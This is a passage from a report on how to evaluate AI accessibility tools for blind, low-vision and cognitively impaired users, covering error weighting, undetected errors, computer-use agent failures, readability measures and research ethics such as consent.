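| Correct and complete | 920 | 880 |
| Missing information, or declined to answer | 10 | 100 |
| Minor error | 30 | 10 |
| Severe error | 40 | 10 |

App A is ahead on the usual measure, with 92% correct compared with 88%. Now count one penalty point for each omission, refusal or minor error, and w points for each severe error:

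App A's penalty = 10 + 30 + 40w = 40 + 40w

App B's penalty = 100 + 10 + 10w = 110 + 10w

If a severe error counts the same as any other failure (w = 1), App A has 80 points and App B has 120, so App A is better. If a severe error counts ten times as much, App A has 440 points and App B has 210, so App B is better.

Nobody can prove that ten is the right weight, and a developer could choose whichever value favours its own product. Reporting the weight at which the ranking changes reduces this problem. The two penalties are equal when 40 + 40w = 110 + 10w, which gives w = 70/30, or about 2.3. Anyone who thinks a severe error is worse than about 2.3 missing answers should therefore prefer App B.

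For medicine labels, most people would probably set the weight far above 2.3, because a missing answer usually means taking another photograph or asking someone, while a wrong dose can put a person in hospital. For someone without allergies who is sorting tins of soup, few mistakes would count as severe, and App A could be the better choice because it gives more complete answers.

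## Completed tasks and errors the user cannot detect

A severe error does less damage if the user notices it in time. The person whose app read the text on a tube of skin medicine as instructions to chew tablets knew at once that something was wrong. To find out how often users miss such errors, an evaluator has to record what users believed as well as what the system got right.

### Accuracy, success and belief

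Model accuracy is the share of a system's answers that are correct. Task success is the share of tasks in which the person got the result they wanted. The user's belief is whether the person thinks the task succeeded. These measures do not always match. An app may read a medicine label correctly, but the blind user then picks up the bottle next to it. Or the app may misread the label, but the user recognises the bottle by its shape and takes the right pill. In the worst case, the user takes the wrong pill and is sure it was the right one.

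Task success also depends on things the model doesn't control. AudioEye, an accessibility company, ran 1,560 attempts by AI agents at tasks on six websites. The agents completed 31% of tasks on the least accessible site and 96% after repairs, according to *AI agents promise digital independence, but what does the research actually show?* in the newsletter A11y explained (2026). AudioEye has a commercial interest in that result, but it's plausible that an agent can't press a button it can't identify.

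### The undetected error rate

An undetected error is a wrong output that the user does not recognise as wrong. Its rate is a product of two others:

undetected error rate = error rate × share of errors not noticed

Here is an illustrative example with invented figures for two apps that read labels.

| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per 1,000 | 100 | 50 |
| Share of errors not noticed | 20% | 60% |
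| Undetected errors per 1,000 | 20 | 30 |

App B makes half as many mistakes as App A, but its users act on more mistakes than App A's users do. This could happen if App A's mistakes are mostly garbled text, while App B's are fluent sentences with a wrong number. App B would be safer by this measure only if its users missed fewer than 40% of its errors.

An evaluator should report the rate of undetected errors alongside the number of correct answers that users reject. Someone who disbelieves every answer has no undetected errors, but also gets nothing from the app.

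### How many errors people noticed

Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, directly measured how well users could detect recognition errors. They gave 12 blind and low-vision people a phone app that could recognise 15 groceries, some as similar as Coca-Cola and Diet Coke. Each person photographed every item twice at home. When the app named an item, the person said whether the name was right and how sure they were. When the app returned "Don't know", they took another picture.

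| Average per person, in 30 trials | Person thought it was right | Person thought it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| App was right | 21.83 | 0.83 |
| App was wrong | 3.67 | 3.17 |

(The four averages add up to 29.5, so a few trials are missing from them.)

The app was wrong about 24% of the time, and participants noticed an average of 49% of its errors. The undetected error rate was therefore about 12% of all answers (0.24 × 0.51). Participants accepted an average of 25.5 answers each, and about one in seven of those was wrong.

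Participants' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. They were certain or very certain in 84% of the trials in which they accepted a wrong answer, and in 90% of those in which they accepted a right one. They also didn't get better at noticing errors with practice. In the second round they decided in 4.2 seconds instead of 6.8, but the share of errors they noticed went from 51% to 46%, which is not a significant change. Eight of the 12 participants disagreed that errors were hard to identify.

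The "about half" figure comes from these groceries and shouldn't be applied to other tasks. Participants noticed when the app confused chicken broth with diced tomatoes, because broth moves differently in its container, but two brands of cola feel the same. Participants also knew the 15 possible answers and had to judge every one, which probably made them more watchful than usual. The share varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points.

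Errors are harder to notice in a longer description. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, built a prototype that prompts three models to describe a picture three times each, then summarises where the nine descriptions agree and differ. Using it, 15 blind and low-vision (BLV) people identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims as they did with a single description.

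That is a large improvement, but the ratio alone doesn't give the rate of undetected errors. Participants could have gone from identifying 2% of unreliable claims to 10%, or from 20% to 98%. They also rated the descriptions as less reliable overall, so an evaluator would want to know whether they had started to doubt true statements too. The method can't reveal a mistake that all three models make.

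### How people check

*Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 26 blind people about how they verify what an app tells them. Many first tried an app on things they already knew, to learn where it goes wrong. To check its answers, participants shook cans, felt the fabric of shirts, asked sighted people, or ran the same picture through a second app. One person had Be My AI read the extension number on an office phone, then dialled it and reached a school counsellor.

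These methods catch some kinds of error far better than others. Participants corrected "dot corn" to "dot com" and "Heetos" to "Cheetos" almost without noticing. But when Seeing AI turned "10/01" in a work document into 1 October, nothing about the date sounded wrong, even though the writer meant 10 January. Checking with a second app can reveal a conflict without showing which answer is right. For one participant, one app identified an object as a clock and another identified it as a hat.

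Adnin and Das (2024), in *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, describe an error that is even harder to detect. They sent blind users of generative AI a photograph of a man walking a dog. Be My AI said the man held his white cane in his left hand and the leash in his right, which is the reverse of the picture. It also called the dog a guide dog, although the dog wore no harness. Someone who can't see the photograph has no reason to doubt this description. The mix-up is harmless here, but swapping two medicine bottles in the same way could cause harm.

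The problem has persisted beyond the apps in these interviews. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a paper on blind and low-vision people who make 3D models, still describes users as unable to confirm AI descriptions independently. It attributes this to systems that give users no accessible way to find errors, rather than to the users' judgement.

The people whom Alharbi and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether it would help for the app to state how sure it was. One said that an "80% accurate" warning would save time by showing when to look for a human reader. Another was too busy to listen to extra information, and a third pointed out that the app has no original to compare its reading with. A confidence figure only helps if it is lower when the answer is wrong, so an evaluator can test the warning by measuring undetected errors with and without it.

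### Accuracy ratings and harm

Many evaluations simply ask users how accurate a system is. In the AFB survey, 59% of the disabled people who used AI image descriptions called them "mostly accurate", compared with 52% of nondisabled users. Yet BLV users were more than twice as likely as nondisabled users to say that a mistake had hurt them. (The 59% covers all 458 disabled users, 168 of them sighted. Hanuschock and Silverman write that BLV users also gave higher ratings, but print no separate figure.)

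One explanation for the high ratings is that people who can't see a picture miss some of the mistakes in its description. The survey's results for AI captions fit this explanation. Disabled users rated captions lower than nondisabled users did, with 50% choosing "mostly accurate" against 59%. Most of the disabled caption users (473 of 527) could hear the speech and compare it with the text, whereas most of the disabled people using image descriptions were blind or had low vision. But blind and low-vision users may also be comparing a description with having none, which would make anyone rate it more generously.

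There are three main candidates for the gap in harm.

The first explanation for the higher rate of reported harm among BLV users is that they can't see the errors. Sighted disabled users reported harm about as rarely (14 of 168, or 8%) as nondisabled users (15 of 164, or 9%), so disability in general is not the cause. Among caption users, deaf and hard-of-hearing people reported the most harm, at 24% (13 of 54). In both cases, the people least able to check the output reported the most harm, but they were also the heaviest users, so the comparison can't show which factor was responsible. The survey also misses some harm from undetected errors, because people can only report harm they know about. For example, someone who ate expired food and never learned why they were ill would have answered "no".

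The second possible explanation is higher stakes, as with medical or financial documents, but the survey didn't measure stakes. The two participants who got wrong answers about a tax form and a tube of medicine caught the mistakes before acting on them, so some of the reported harms may have been near misses.

The third is exposure, since 51% of BLV users had AI describe something every day, compared with 9% of sighted users. The survey gives only broad bands of frequency, so the effect is estimated here by assuming that daily users ask for 30 descriptions a month, weekly users for 4 and everyone else for 1.

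| | BLV users | Sighted users |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a harmful mistake | 61 of 290 (21%) | 29 of 332 (9%) |
| Assumed uses per person per month | 16.9 | 4.6 |
| Uses by the whole group per month | about 4,900 | about 1,500 |
| People harmed per 1,000 monthly uses | 12 | 19 |

(The published shares for sighted users add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong, but correcting the weekly or the less-than-weekly share would change the result only slightly.)

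Per user, BLV people reported harm 2.4 times as often as sighted people. Per use, they reported it about a third less often. The two measures are connected:

harm per user = uses per user × harm per use

They point in opposite directions here because BLV users made 3.7 times as many uses, which is more than the 2.4-fold difference in harm.

The harm per use is a rough estimate. The survey counted each harmed person once, no matter how many times they were harmed. If the 61 BLV users had about 94 harmful mistakes between them and the 29 sighted users had one each, the two rates would be equal. The estimate also assumes that both groups had been using the tools for the same length of time. But many "daily" users probably ask for far more than one description a day, which would lower the BLV rate further. The calculation does show that exposure alone could account for the whole gap.

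Harm per use is the better measure for comparing two models, or for deciding whether to trust an app to read the next label. Harm per user shows how much of the harm falls on a group. A low rate per use can still add up for a blind person who needs 20 descriptions a day and can reduce the risk only by reading less. To separate the three explanations, an evaluator would have to log what people used the app for, whether the answer was right, whether they noticed any errors and what happened next.

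### When an agent does the task

Users of a computer-use agent have to work out what has changed in a document or a setting. In the diary study by Kodandaram and colleagues, the eight blind participants worked in 12 desktop applications through OLLA, an interface that gave audio feedback after each action and when the agent judged that it had finished. GPT-5 completed 52.5% of the 1,258 commands and partly completed others, but made no valid progress or produced the wrong result on 13%.

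Four annotators decided which commands had succeeded. They first did each task themselves to establish the necessary steps, then compared those steps with the recording of what the agent did. This is a sound way to measure task success, but the study doesn't count how many of the 597 unsuccessful commands the participants thought had worked.

The types of failure give some idea of which ones a blind person could miss. A command could fail in more than one way.

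| What went wrong | Example | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Acted on a control that wasn't there | Looked for password protection under the wrong tab in Word | 147 of 597 failures |
| Missed an option behind another menu | Stopped at the edge of the visible grid when inserting a 15-by-15 table | 128 of 597 |
| Followed a familiar procedure | Used Word's steps in OneNote | 102 of 597 |
| Chose a default | Picked standard margins instead of the requested ones | 68 of 597 |
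| Lost part of the request | Changed the font but not its size | 89 of 431 partial completions |
| Stopped at the wrong time | Kept adding new sheets in Excel | 76 of 431 |

A sighted person would probably see at a glance that a page number isn't centred. A screen reader can report alignment and font size, but the user has to think to ask. Errors in formulas are harder to notice, even for sighted users, because an average over the wrong cells still produces a believable number. An agent can also mislead the user when it reports that it failed. In one case, the agent wrongly reported that Word had no option for the margins the user wanted, and a user who believed it would have stopped looking.

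The 52.5% covers only the tasks people chose to attempt. Some participants kept the agent away from banking, passwords and personal documents. Others gave up on a type of task after it failed, and some who had trouble with advanced formatting in Word didn't try similar edits in OneNote. A success rate can therefore rise because users have stopped attempting difficult tasks.

Kodandaram and colleagues later ran the same commands on four other models, starting each time from a freshly opened application.

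| Model | Commands completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 43.9% |
| UI-TARS 1.5 | 39.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 37.9% |

The gap between the first two is not statistically significant, even before adjusting for each person having contributed well over a hundred commands. The ranking also varied by application. Claude completed more commands than GPT-5 in Excel, and Gemini did best in Zoom.

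Reruns like these are an easy way to compare models on tasks blind people really asked for, but they can't show whether a user would have noticed a failure, rephrased the command or stopped the agent halfway. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because GPT-5 worked live on the participants' own computers. Its failures influenced what they asked for next, so the set of commands probably leans towards tasks it could do. All five models are now out of date, and current ones would very likely complete more. The commands and recordings are public, so others can test this. Even if newer models fail less often, users may not notice a larger share of the failures, since people who have seen an agent succeed 50 times may stop checking.

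When users already have a way of doing a task, it is useful to compare an AI system with that method. *Conversational AI for Digital Accessibility*, by Esposito, Lanzilotti and colleagues, had 30 blind and low-vision people try browsing the web by conversation and compared this with using a screen reader. A11y explained reports that task success and user experience were better with the conversational prototype. That is encouraging for the design, though a research prototype is a poor guide to what commercial agents do on any website. Conversation can also make omissions harder to detect, because the system may summarise text that a screen reader would read out, and users can't tell from a summary what it left out.

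Hu and colleagues define a "silent failure" as an agent acting on wrong information without revealing any uncertainty. They argue that evaluators should measure more than task completion. For medicine labels, they would measure accuracy on critical fields, such as dose and frequency, and how often retaking the photograph solves the problem. For navigation, they would replace measures like travel time with the rate of unsafe instructions and the share of errors from which the user recovers. These measures are sensible, but Hu and colleagues base their argument on 778 published tasks that they did not watch agents attempt, although A11y explained calls these "real-world assistance instances".

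### Time and effort

An accuracy score leaves out the time that checking takes. One of the people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed described spending about six minutes finding the barcode on a product from a Mexican shop, only for Seeing AI not to recognise it. A test would record those six minutes as one failure. In the grocery study, the app answered "Don't know" 216 times over 360 trials, and each time the participant had to take another picture. None of that effort affects the 76% accuracy. A stricter threshold for answering would probably have reduced the errors but required still more photographs.

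Checking can use up everything that a tool saves. Suppose, as an illustration, that an app answers in 20 seconds and that a sighted volunteer takes 120. If the user has the volunteer check a share q of the app's answers, then

average time = 20 + 120q seconds

A person who checks every answer needs 140 seconds and would save time by calling the volunteer straight away. Checking one answer in four reduces the average to 50 seconds. The app saves time only if the person can leave at least one answer in six unchecked.

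Users who never check the output will be the fastest and have the most undetected errors, so evaluators should report time and undetected errors together. Skipping checks is common. Hong and Kacorri asked participants about each app they used, and in nine of the 20 pairings of a person and an app, the person never verified the output. Blind participants in Adnin and Das's study decided whether to check partly by weighing what was at stake and how believable the answer was. That makes sense, but believability is a poor guide when the errors are plausible.

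An evaluator also needs to know how long the task takes without AI. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues recorded eight sighted and eight blind or low-vision people doing everyday computer tasks, and recordings like these can provide this baseline. Timing should continue until the user is satisfied that the result is right, and the report should include failed attempts and any help from other people.

Users don't always want the fastest help, though. One participant told Kodandaram and colleagues, "I may not want it to do the whole task for me." Another wanted the agent to explain how an application was organised so that they could manage alone the next time. If evaluators measured only completion time, that explanation would make the agent look slow at a task such as inserting a table.

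## Evaluating AI with people with cognitive impairments

An evaluator can open the document to check whether a computer-use agent inserted a table. But when a person with an intellectual disability asks a chatbot how to renew a bus pass, success depends on whether they understood the answer, which the evaluator can't observe directly. A method of checking understanding that suits a dyslexic student may fail with someone who has dementia.

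### Why one score is not enough

Suppose the chatbot explains how to get the bus pass in eight written steps. A dyslexic person may read them slowly but follow them easily when a phone reads them aloud. Someone with dementia may understand each step but forget which ones they have done. Someone with ADHD may stop reading before the step about the photograph. Someone with an intellectual disability may not know what "proof of address" means.

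Aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, can make it hard to ask an AI system a question, because the person may know what they want to ask but be unable to find the words. According to *Harnessing AI for aphasia*, a case report on one adult who wrote with ChatGPT's help, aphasia can affect speaking, understanding, reading and writing. Reading an answer aloud might therefore do little for a person with aphasia, even when it solves the problem for a person with dyslexia.

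Suppose a read-aloud button raises dyslexic users' success from 50% to 80% and leaves users with dementia at 40%. With equal numbers in each group, the combined score rises from 45% to 60%. A developer might conclude that the button helps people with cognitive impairments a little, when it helps only the dyslexic users, and helps them a lot. The term "cognitive impairments" can also cover anxiety and depression, as it does in *Cognitive*, the UK Department for Education's guide to testing online services.

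People with the same diagnosis also differ. *Swinburne AI reading tool boosts support for dyslexia* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that researchers at Swinburne University of Technology built an AI reading tool for dyslexia and found that no single feature helped every user. Evaluators could instead group people by what they need. Equal Entry's *Benchmarking Usability and the Cognitive Accessibility Frontier* says that Fable, a company that runs product tests with disabled people, uses three groups: memory, reading and writing, and attention. These groups are convenient for designers, but the memory group would still combine a forgetful student with a person whose dementia will get worse during a long study.

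Published tests of chatbots with people who have ADHD are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from autistic users' own accounts in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*. Some of these users have trouble starting tasks and organising their thoughts, as many people with ADHD do, and they typed everything on their minds into ChatGPT to get started. To measure this benefit, an evaluator would have to record whether people started and finished the task, which a comprehension test does not do.

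### Ways to measure understanding

| Measure | What the person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension questions | Answers questions about the text, usually by choosing from a list | Guesses earn points, and the person has to understand the questions too |
| Recall | Says or writes what they remember | Tests memory, and often writing, as well as understanding |
| Reading time | Reads while a device keeps time | Skipping looks like fast reading |
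| Perceived difficulty | Rates the text from hard to easy | A person can find a text easy and still misunderstand it |
| Following instructions | Does what the text describes | Takes longer to set up, and works only for texts that tell people to do something |

The right measure depends on how people will use the system's answer. A recall test is fair for a voice assistant that reads out a recipe once, because the person has to remember the amount of flour on the way to the cupboard, but it is unfair to a person with dementia when they could normally keep the answer on the screen.

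The measure closest to the result the user wants is whether they can follow the AI's instructions. Xue (2026), in *Leveraging AI Chatbots to Empower Students with Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities*, used this measure for a ChatGPT-based guide to Microsoft Teams, scoring the percentage of steps that a student completed correctly and without help.

People can do the right thing without understanding why. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) quotes an older adult with cognitive impairment whose app warned them to leave a decision to family: "I didn't fully understand, but I stopped anyway." A test that measures only what people do would count this as a success. Compliance alone may be good enough for a safety warning, but a person who doesn't know why they stopped can't judge when it would be safe to go on.

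### Simplified texts and readers with intellectual disabilities

Developers usually have experts or crowdworkers judge automatically simplified text. *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities* (Säuberli, Deilen and colleagues, 2024) gave such text to 18 people from an Austrian educational programme for people with intellectual disabilities. Most of them were autistic or had Down syndrome or a developmental delay. A control group of 18 people without cognitive impairments, mostly current or former students, read the same texts.

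The study used 12 German texts of 100 to 600 words, each in three versions: the original, one simplified by trained experts, and one from an automatic simplifier. The simplifier used mBART, a much weaker language model than those behind current chatbots. The participants read four texts on each of three days. Nobody read the same text twice, and each version of each text had the same number of readers.

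Participants read a text on a tablet, then rated its difficulty on a five-point scale with words, colours and faces. The text then reappeared with four multiple-choice questions, shown one at a time, so participants didn't have to answer from memory. The tablet also recorded how fast they read and how long they took to answer.

To compare the versions, the researchers used a Rasch model, which estimates the chance of a correct answer as

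chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = overall level + reader's ability − question's difficulty − version's difficulty

This prevents a version from looking hard just because weaker readers happened to get it.

Readers with intellectual disabilities answered 47.5% of the questions correctly, and the control group answered 92.8%. Each question had four options, so guessing every time would score about 25%. If people either knew an answer or guessed at random, a group that knew a share k of the answers would score k + 0.25 × (1 − k), which makes k about 30% for the readers with intellectual disabilities and 90% for the control group. The 45-point gap isn't due to disability alone, since the control group came from university mailing lists and all its members were native German speakers, while three of the readers with intellectual disabilities were not.

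Säuberli and colleagues assumed that the experts' versions really were easier than the originals, so a good measure should detect the difference.

| Measure | Readers with intellectual disabilities | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Somewhat more with the experts' version | Clearly more with the experts' version |
| Difficulty rating | No clear difference | Experts' version clearly easier |
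| Time to answer | Slightly shorter with the experts' version | Shorter with the experts' version |
| Reading speed | Originals fastest, probably because people skipped them | No clear difference |

Comprehension questions were the best measure for the readers with intellectual disabilities, and ratings were the worst. These readers rated the automatic versions slightly easier than the originals, but their answers improved only modestly. The automatic versions may have looked like the simplified texts these readers were used to. Relying on the ratings could have made a developer too optimistic about the simplifier. Testing only on people without disabilities would also have been misleading, because the automatic versions were probably a little harder than the originals for the control group.

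Reading speed helped show who had skipped the text. The readers with intellectual disabilities averaged 203 words a minute and the control group 168, even though the control group understood more. Some of the readers with intellectual disabilities had speeds of thousands of words a minute, which means they had not read the text. Skipping it put them at little disadvantage, because the text was shown again with the questions. An evaluator who holds back the questions until the person has had time to read, or who notes implausible speeds, can distinguish a text that was hard to understand from one that was not read.

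Nobody has firmly established that expert simplification helps these readers. Säuberli and colleagues cite a test in which people with Down syndrome liked the simplified texts but showed no significant difference in comprehension between those and the originals. Another study they cite found that negation and personal pronouns, often assumed to be too hard for readers with intellectual disabilities, caused its 28 participants hardly any trouble. *Easy Read Health Information for People With Intellectual Disabilities*, a review of simplified health leaflets, found 14 studies with some evidence of benefit, but only four were experiments. If the experts' versions were no easier for some readers, a measure that showed no difference between the original and simplified texts was accurate.

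The automatic simplifier also deleted the answers to 9 of the 48 questions, and the researchers left those 9 out of its results. All 9 must have been among the 36 questions about details, so a quarter of the details tested were missing. Leaving those questions out is reasonable for measuring how readable the remaining text is. But a readable text doesn't help someone who needs an office's opening hours if it omits them, so an evaluation should report missing details as well as comprehension.

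### Highlighted texts and dyslexic readers

Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Let AI Read First*, had GPT-4 mark up a text instead of rewriting it. The model put names and dates in bold, highlighted key sentences and underlined anything unusual. The researchers recruited 150 people online who had a dyslexia diagnosis, were getting one, or strongly suspected they had dyslexia. Each read the same 338-word passage about an Egyptian pyramid in one of three forms: plain, with GPT-4's markings, or with Bionic Reading, a commercial tool that puts the first letters of words in bold. After leaving out two people who failed an attention check, the results were:

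| Measure | Plain text | Bionic Reading | GPT-4 markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall questions, out of 6 | 3.44 | 3.53 | 3.71 |
| Details in free recall, out of 10 | 5.51 | 4.96 | 5.87 |
| Picked both true statements out of six | 64.7% | 67.3% | 72.9% |
| Reading time, in seconds | 118 | 123 | 118 |

Zhao and colleagues say in their abstract that the markings significantly improve reading performance, but only one of their four measures, free recall, differed significantly across the three groups. Much of that difference came from the low score for Bionic Reading. Readers with the markings scored 0.36 points higher than readers of plain text, while scores within each group had a standard deviation of more than 2. A rough calculation suggests that this gap could easily be chance. The same goes for the 8-point advantage in picking true statements, for which the researchers report no significance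 test. The markings may still help, and the researchers suggest that some of their questions were too easy to show it.

One recall question asked where the pyramid stands and offered "Saqquira", "Saqqara", "Saqqura" and "Saqqarua". A dyslexic person could remember the place and still pick the wrong spelling. Free recall required typing, which is also harder for many dyslexic people. Spoken questions and answers would have tested their understanding better.

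People who saw GPT-4's markings were more satisfied than people who saw Bionic Reading. As in the Austrian study, the difference was clearer in people's opinions than in their comprehension.

### Readability formulas and AI judges

Tests with readers take time, so developers often use a formula. The best-known one for English is Flesch Reading Ease, where a higher score means an easier text:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

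Suppose a medicine has to be taken before meals, and a chatbot simplifies the instructions.

| Text | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| "Administer one tablet prior to meals." | 46 | Yes |
| "Take one pill before food." | 100 | Yes |
| "Take one pill after food." | 100 | No |
| "Food one before take pill." | 100 | Makes no sense |

The formula rightly gives the second version a better score for its short words, but it gives the same score to the wrong instruction and the scrambled one. It measures the length of words and sentences, not what they mean or who is reading.

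Optimising a text for a readability formula can damage its meaning. In *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Dyslexia-Friendly Text Summarization Using GPT-4o* (2026), researchers had GPT-4o summarise 2,000 news articles and revise each summary until it scored at least 90 for readability. After two rounds of revision, changes in meaning outweighed the gain in readability. No dyslexic people read the summaries, so it is unknown whether a score of 90 helps them.

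An AI judge can notice that "after food" is wrong, but its ability to follow a text is no evidence that a person with dementia or dyslexia could, because it doesn't lose its place in a list, tire after two paragraphs or mix up similar spellings. The judge also measures only what its instructions ask for. *Who Gets Left Behind?* (Dash, Bangera and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to judge whether answers to questions such as how to make workplaces accessible covered nine categories of disability. An answer got the top mark for a category if it listed several specific aids, such as screen readers, Braille devices and tactile maps. This is a sensible way to check for breadth, but it rewards the long, dense answers that many people with cognitive impairments find hardest to read.

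The researchers checked the judge model's marks against another model's. Agreement between two models shows that they applied the instructions in the same way. To show that a judge model can predict comprehension, an evaluator would have to compare its marks with the answers of people from each group separately.

### People using language models

Few studies have measured how well people with cognitive impairments do with a current language model. *An Investigation Of The Impact Of Using Artificial Intelligence* (Redmon, 2026) tested 16 middle and high school students with intellectual and developmental disabilities. Each student read some science and social studies passages in their original form and others that an AI system had adapted to the student's reading level, then wrote down what they remembered. The 11 stronger readers remembered significantly more from the adapted passages (p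 = 0.016, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce). The five weakest readers showed no significant improvement.

The result for the weakest readers doesn't show that adapted texts are useless to them. Five people are too few to show any effect that isn't large, and some students who understood more may have been unable to write it down. The gain among the stronger readers is more convincing, though the system also generated an assessment to match each adapted passage. If those assessments were easier, they would account for part of the gain.

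Using a chatbot is harder than reading a text that somebody else has had adapted. In HumanAI, a Spanish research project, 16 university students with intellectual disabilities used ChatGPT to research information, classify concepts and write a formal text. Although they had just had a lesson on how to ask it questions, they had trouble phrasing questions and understanding and checking the answers, and they did not ask for simpler language. These are the researchers' first impressions, without scores to support them, but they suggest that a chatbot's ability to simplify on request should not count in its favour unless users make the request.

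*MTCAI* is a tool that rewrites the summaries patients get after a medical visit for adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities. The rewritten summaries reached a US second-grade reading level (about age seven). All five adults who tried them preferred them to the originals, and the researchers report better comprehension. But the evidence for better comprehension is qualitative, and people who prefer a summary could still misread important details, such as a dose.

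For dementia and aphasia, the evidence comes mostly from interviews. Meng and colleagues studied 45 people aged 60 or over with cognitive impairments who used medical chatbots, memory training, health apps or AI companions. They interviewed 31 and spoke to a doctor or relative about each of the other 14. Almost all the people with mild impairments described some conflict between safety and independence. One wanted to change the time of a reminder, but the app required a second person's face first. Nobody measured whether such restrictions prevented any mistakes, or how many harmless actions they blocked.

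Meng and colleagues also conclude that these conflicts become less visible as impairment gets worse, because people are less able to notice or object to restrictions. This is plausible, but every account of a person with severe impairment came from a doctor or relative, so some conflicts may have been invisible only because nobody could ask the person.

*R-SPEAK, an AI-Based Smartphone App to Enhance Communication* describes an app that uses a language model to turn the broken speech of people with aphasia into full sentences. Four people with aphasia and one carer tried the app and gave their opinions in interviews. To choose the model, the researchers had compared how eight models interpreted recorded speech, and treated the interpretations they agreed were best as the ground truth. But only the speakers could have confirmed what they meant, and researchers can all agree on a fluent sentence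 that is wrong. A better test would show the speaker several interpretations, perhaps with pictures, and have them point to the right one.

Dove, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Co‐creating CUE‐D*, describe plans to film 20 people with dementia as they use a voice assistant for set tasks, such as asking for a reminder. The study may provide some measured results for dementia, but its planned sample is much smaller than those in research on general readers. For example, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) tested AI-simplified texts on 4,563 people.

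### Getting reliable answers

People who find a question confusing, or who want to please the person asking, may agree with whatever it suggests. An evaluator can detect this by asking opposite versions of the question at different points in the session. If 16 out of 20 people agree that an answer was easy to understand, and 10 agree that it was hard, at least 6 must have agreed with both. If the right answer to every question in a comprehension test is "yes", someone who always says "yes" gets full marks, so half the right answers should be "no".

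The System Usability Scale, a widely used questionnaire, deals with this problem by alternating five positive and five negative statements about a product. Agreeing with a positive statement raises the score, and agreeing with a negative one lowers it. Someone who strongly agrees with all ten gets 50 out of 100, whatever the product is like. This prevents their answers from making a bad product look excellent, but the score still doesn't reflect how usable it is. Negative statements are also harder to understand, so they may confuse some people.

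Fable found that the wording did not suit many disabled people. For example, one statement is about needing the support of a technical person, but a blind colleague who is an expert with computers sometimes needed help from somebody who could see, rather than technical help. Fable's version of the statement is about needing another person's help, technical or not, to use the whole website. According to Equal Entry, Fable also planned a version for people with cognitive impairments.

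Even a yes-or-no question can be too general. In *Findings from a Cognitive Interview Study with Adults with Intellectual Disability*, MacFadyen and Wilmot (2024) asked 10 adults, "Do you have difficulty learning things?" Five said yes, one said no, and four gave neither answer, often because the answer depended on what they were learning. When the interviewer asked further, most of these four could talk about particular things they had found hard. The person who said no later described co-workers correcting her mistakes. An evaluator is therefore likely to get a more useful answer by asking "Did you know which button to press?" than "Was the chatbot easy to use?"

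Tiredness can be mistaken for a difference between products. If everyone tries chatbot A first and chatbot B an hour later, B may look worse because people have stopped concentrating, so half the participants should start with B. Short sessions on several days, as in the Austrian study, also help, and they show how much a person's results vary from day to day. Someone with dementia who succeeds with A on Monday and fails with B on Thursday may just have had a worse day on Thursday, so each person needs to try both products on more than one day.

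### Relatives and carers

Many people with cognitive impairments can answer for themselves. *Responsiveness to self-report interview questions by adults with intellectual and developmental disability* analysed interviews with 11,391 American users of disability services, in which nobody else could answer for them. In the interviewers' judgement, 62.1% of these people answered the questions, understood them and were consistent. An evaluator who accepts only direct answers could exclude more than a third of such a group, probably those who have the most trouble with the product, though some of them might have been able to answer more specific questions.

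Evaluators usually ask a proxy, such as a relative or carer, to answer on the person's behalf. Proxies can report what they have seen, such as whether the person opened the app or took their medication. They are less reliable on whether the person found an answer confusing or a restriction humiliating. They may also have their own interests. For example, a tired carer may welcome a chatbot that keeps a relative busy for hours.

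Meng and colleagues used proxies' accounts only for behaviour the proxies could observe, and drew conclusions about feelings and independence only from the people they had interviewed directly. When accounts differed, they treated the disagreement as a finding and did not assume the carer was right. Evaluators who report scores should likewise keep proxies' answers separate from users' answers. If a user says a chatbot is easy to use but her daughter has to step in to help every evening, averaging their ratings hides a problem that is clear when the two accounts are read together.

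A helper can also change what happens in the test. One participant in the same study showed an app's advice to his or her daughter, who read it and decided what to do. The task may have gone well, but that would only show that the app works for the two of them together. Even a helper who nods at the right option can turn a failure into a success. An evaluator can use video recordings to spot such help and note who did each step.

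### Consent

People must understand a study to consent to it, but many consent forms are harder to read than anything in the test. *Evaluating an informed consent process designed to improve inclusion* (2023) observes that researchers enrol some adults with intellectual disabilities in studies they may not understand, while such adults remain underrepresented in research. The 21 adults in that study went through an ordinary consent process, an easy-to-read one and a conversational one, and answered questions that tested their understanding. Evaluators can also check understanding by asking people to explain in their own words what will happen and what they can refuse.

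MacFadyen and Wilmot had two staff members explain the study on the day, and the interviewer asked for consent twice. They also let people practise refusing. One woman chose the word "skip" and later used it to avoid questions about money. People who tend to agree with everything especially need this practice, because without it their agreement to take part may be as unreliable as their agreement with a rating.

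Some people with severe impairments may not be legally able to consent for themselves. Meng and colleagues also asked carers for consent when a person's capacity was limited. All 18 readers with intellectual disabilities in the Austrian study could legally sign for themselves, which kept consent simple, but the results may not apply to people who cannot. When somebody else gives legal consent, the evaluator should still stop if the participant seems unwilling or upset.

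Participants also need to know that the evaluator, and perhaps the chatbot's developer, will store what they type. One of Meng and colleagues' interviewees said of an app's recording notice, "I don't dare to say everything." A test that records every conversation may therefore miss the private questions some people most want to ask a chatbot.

### Extra time and help

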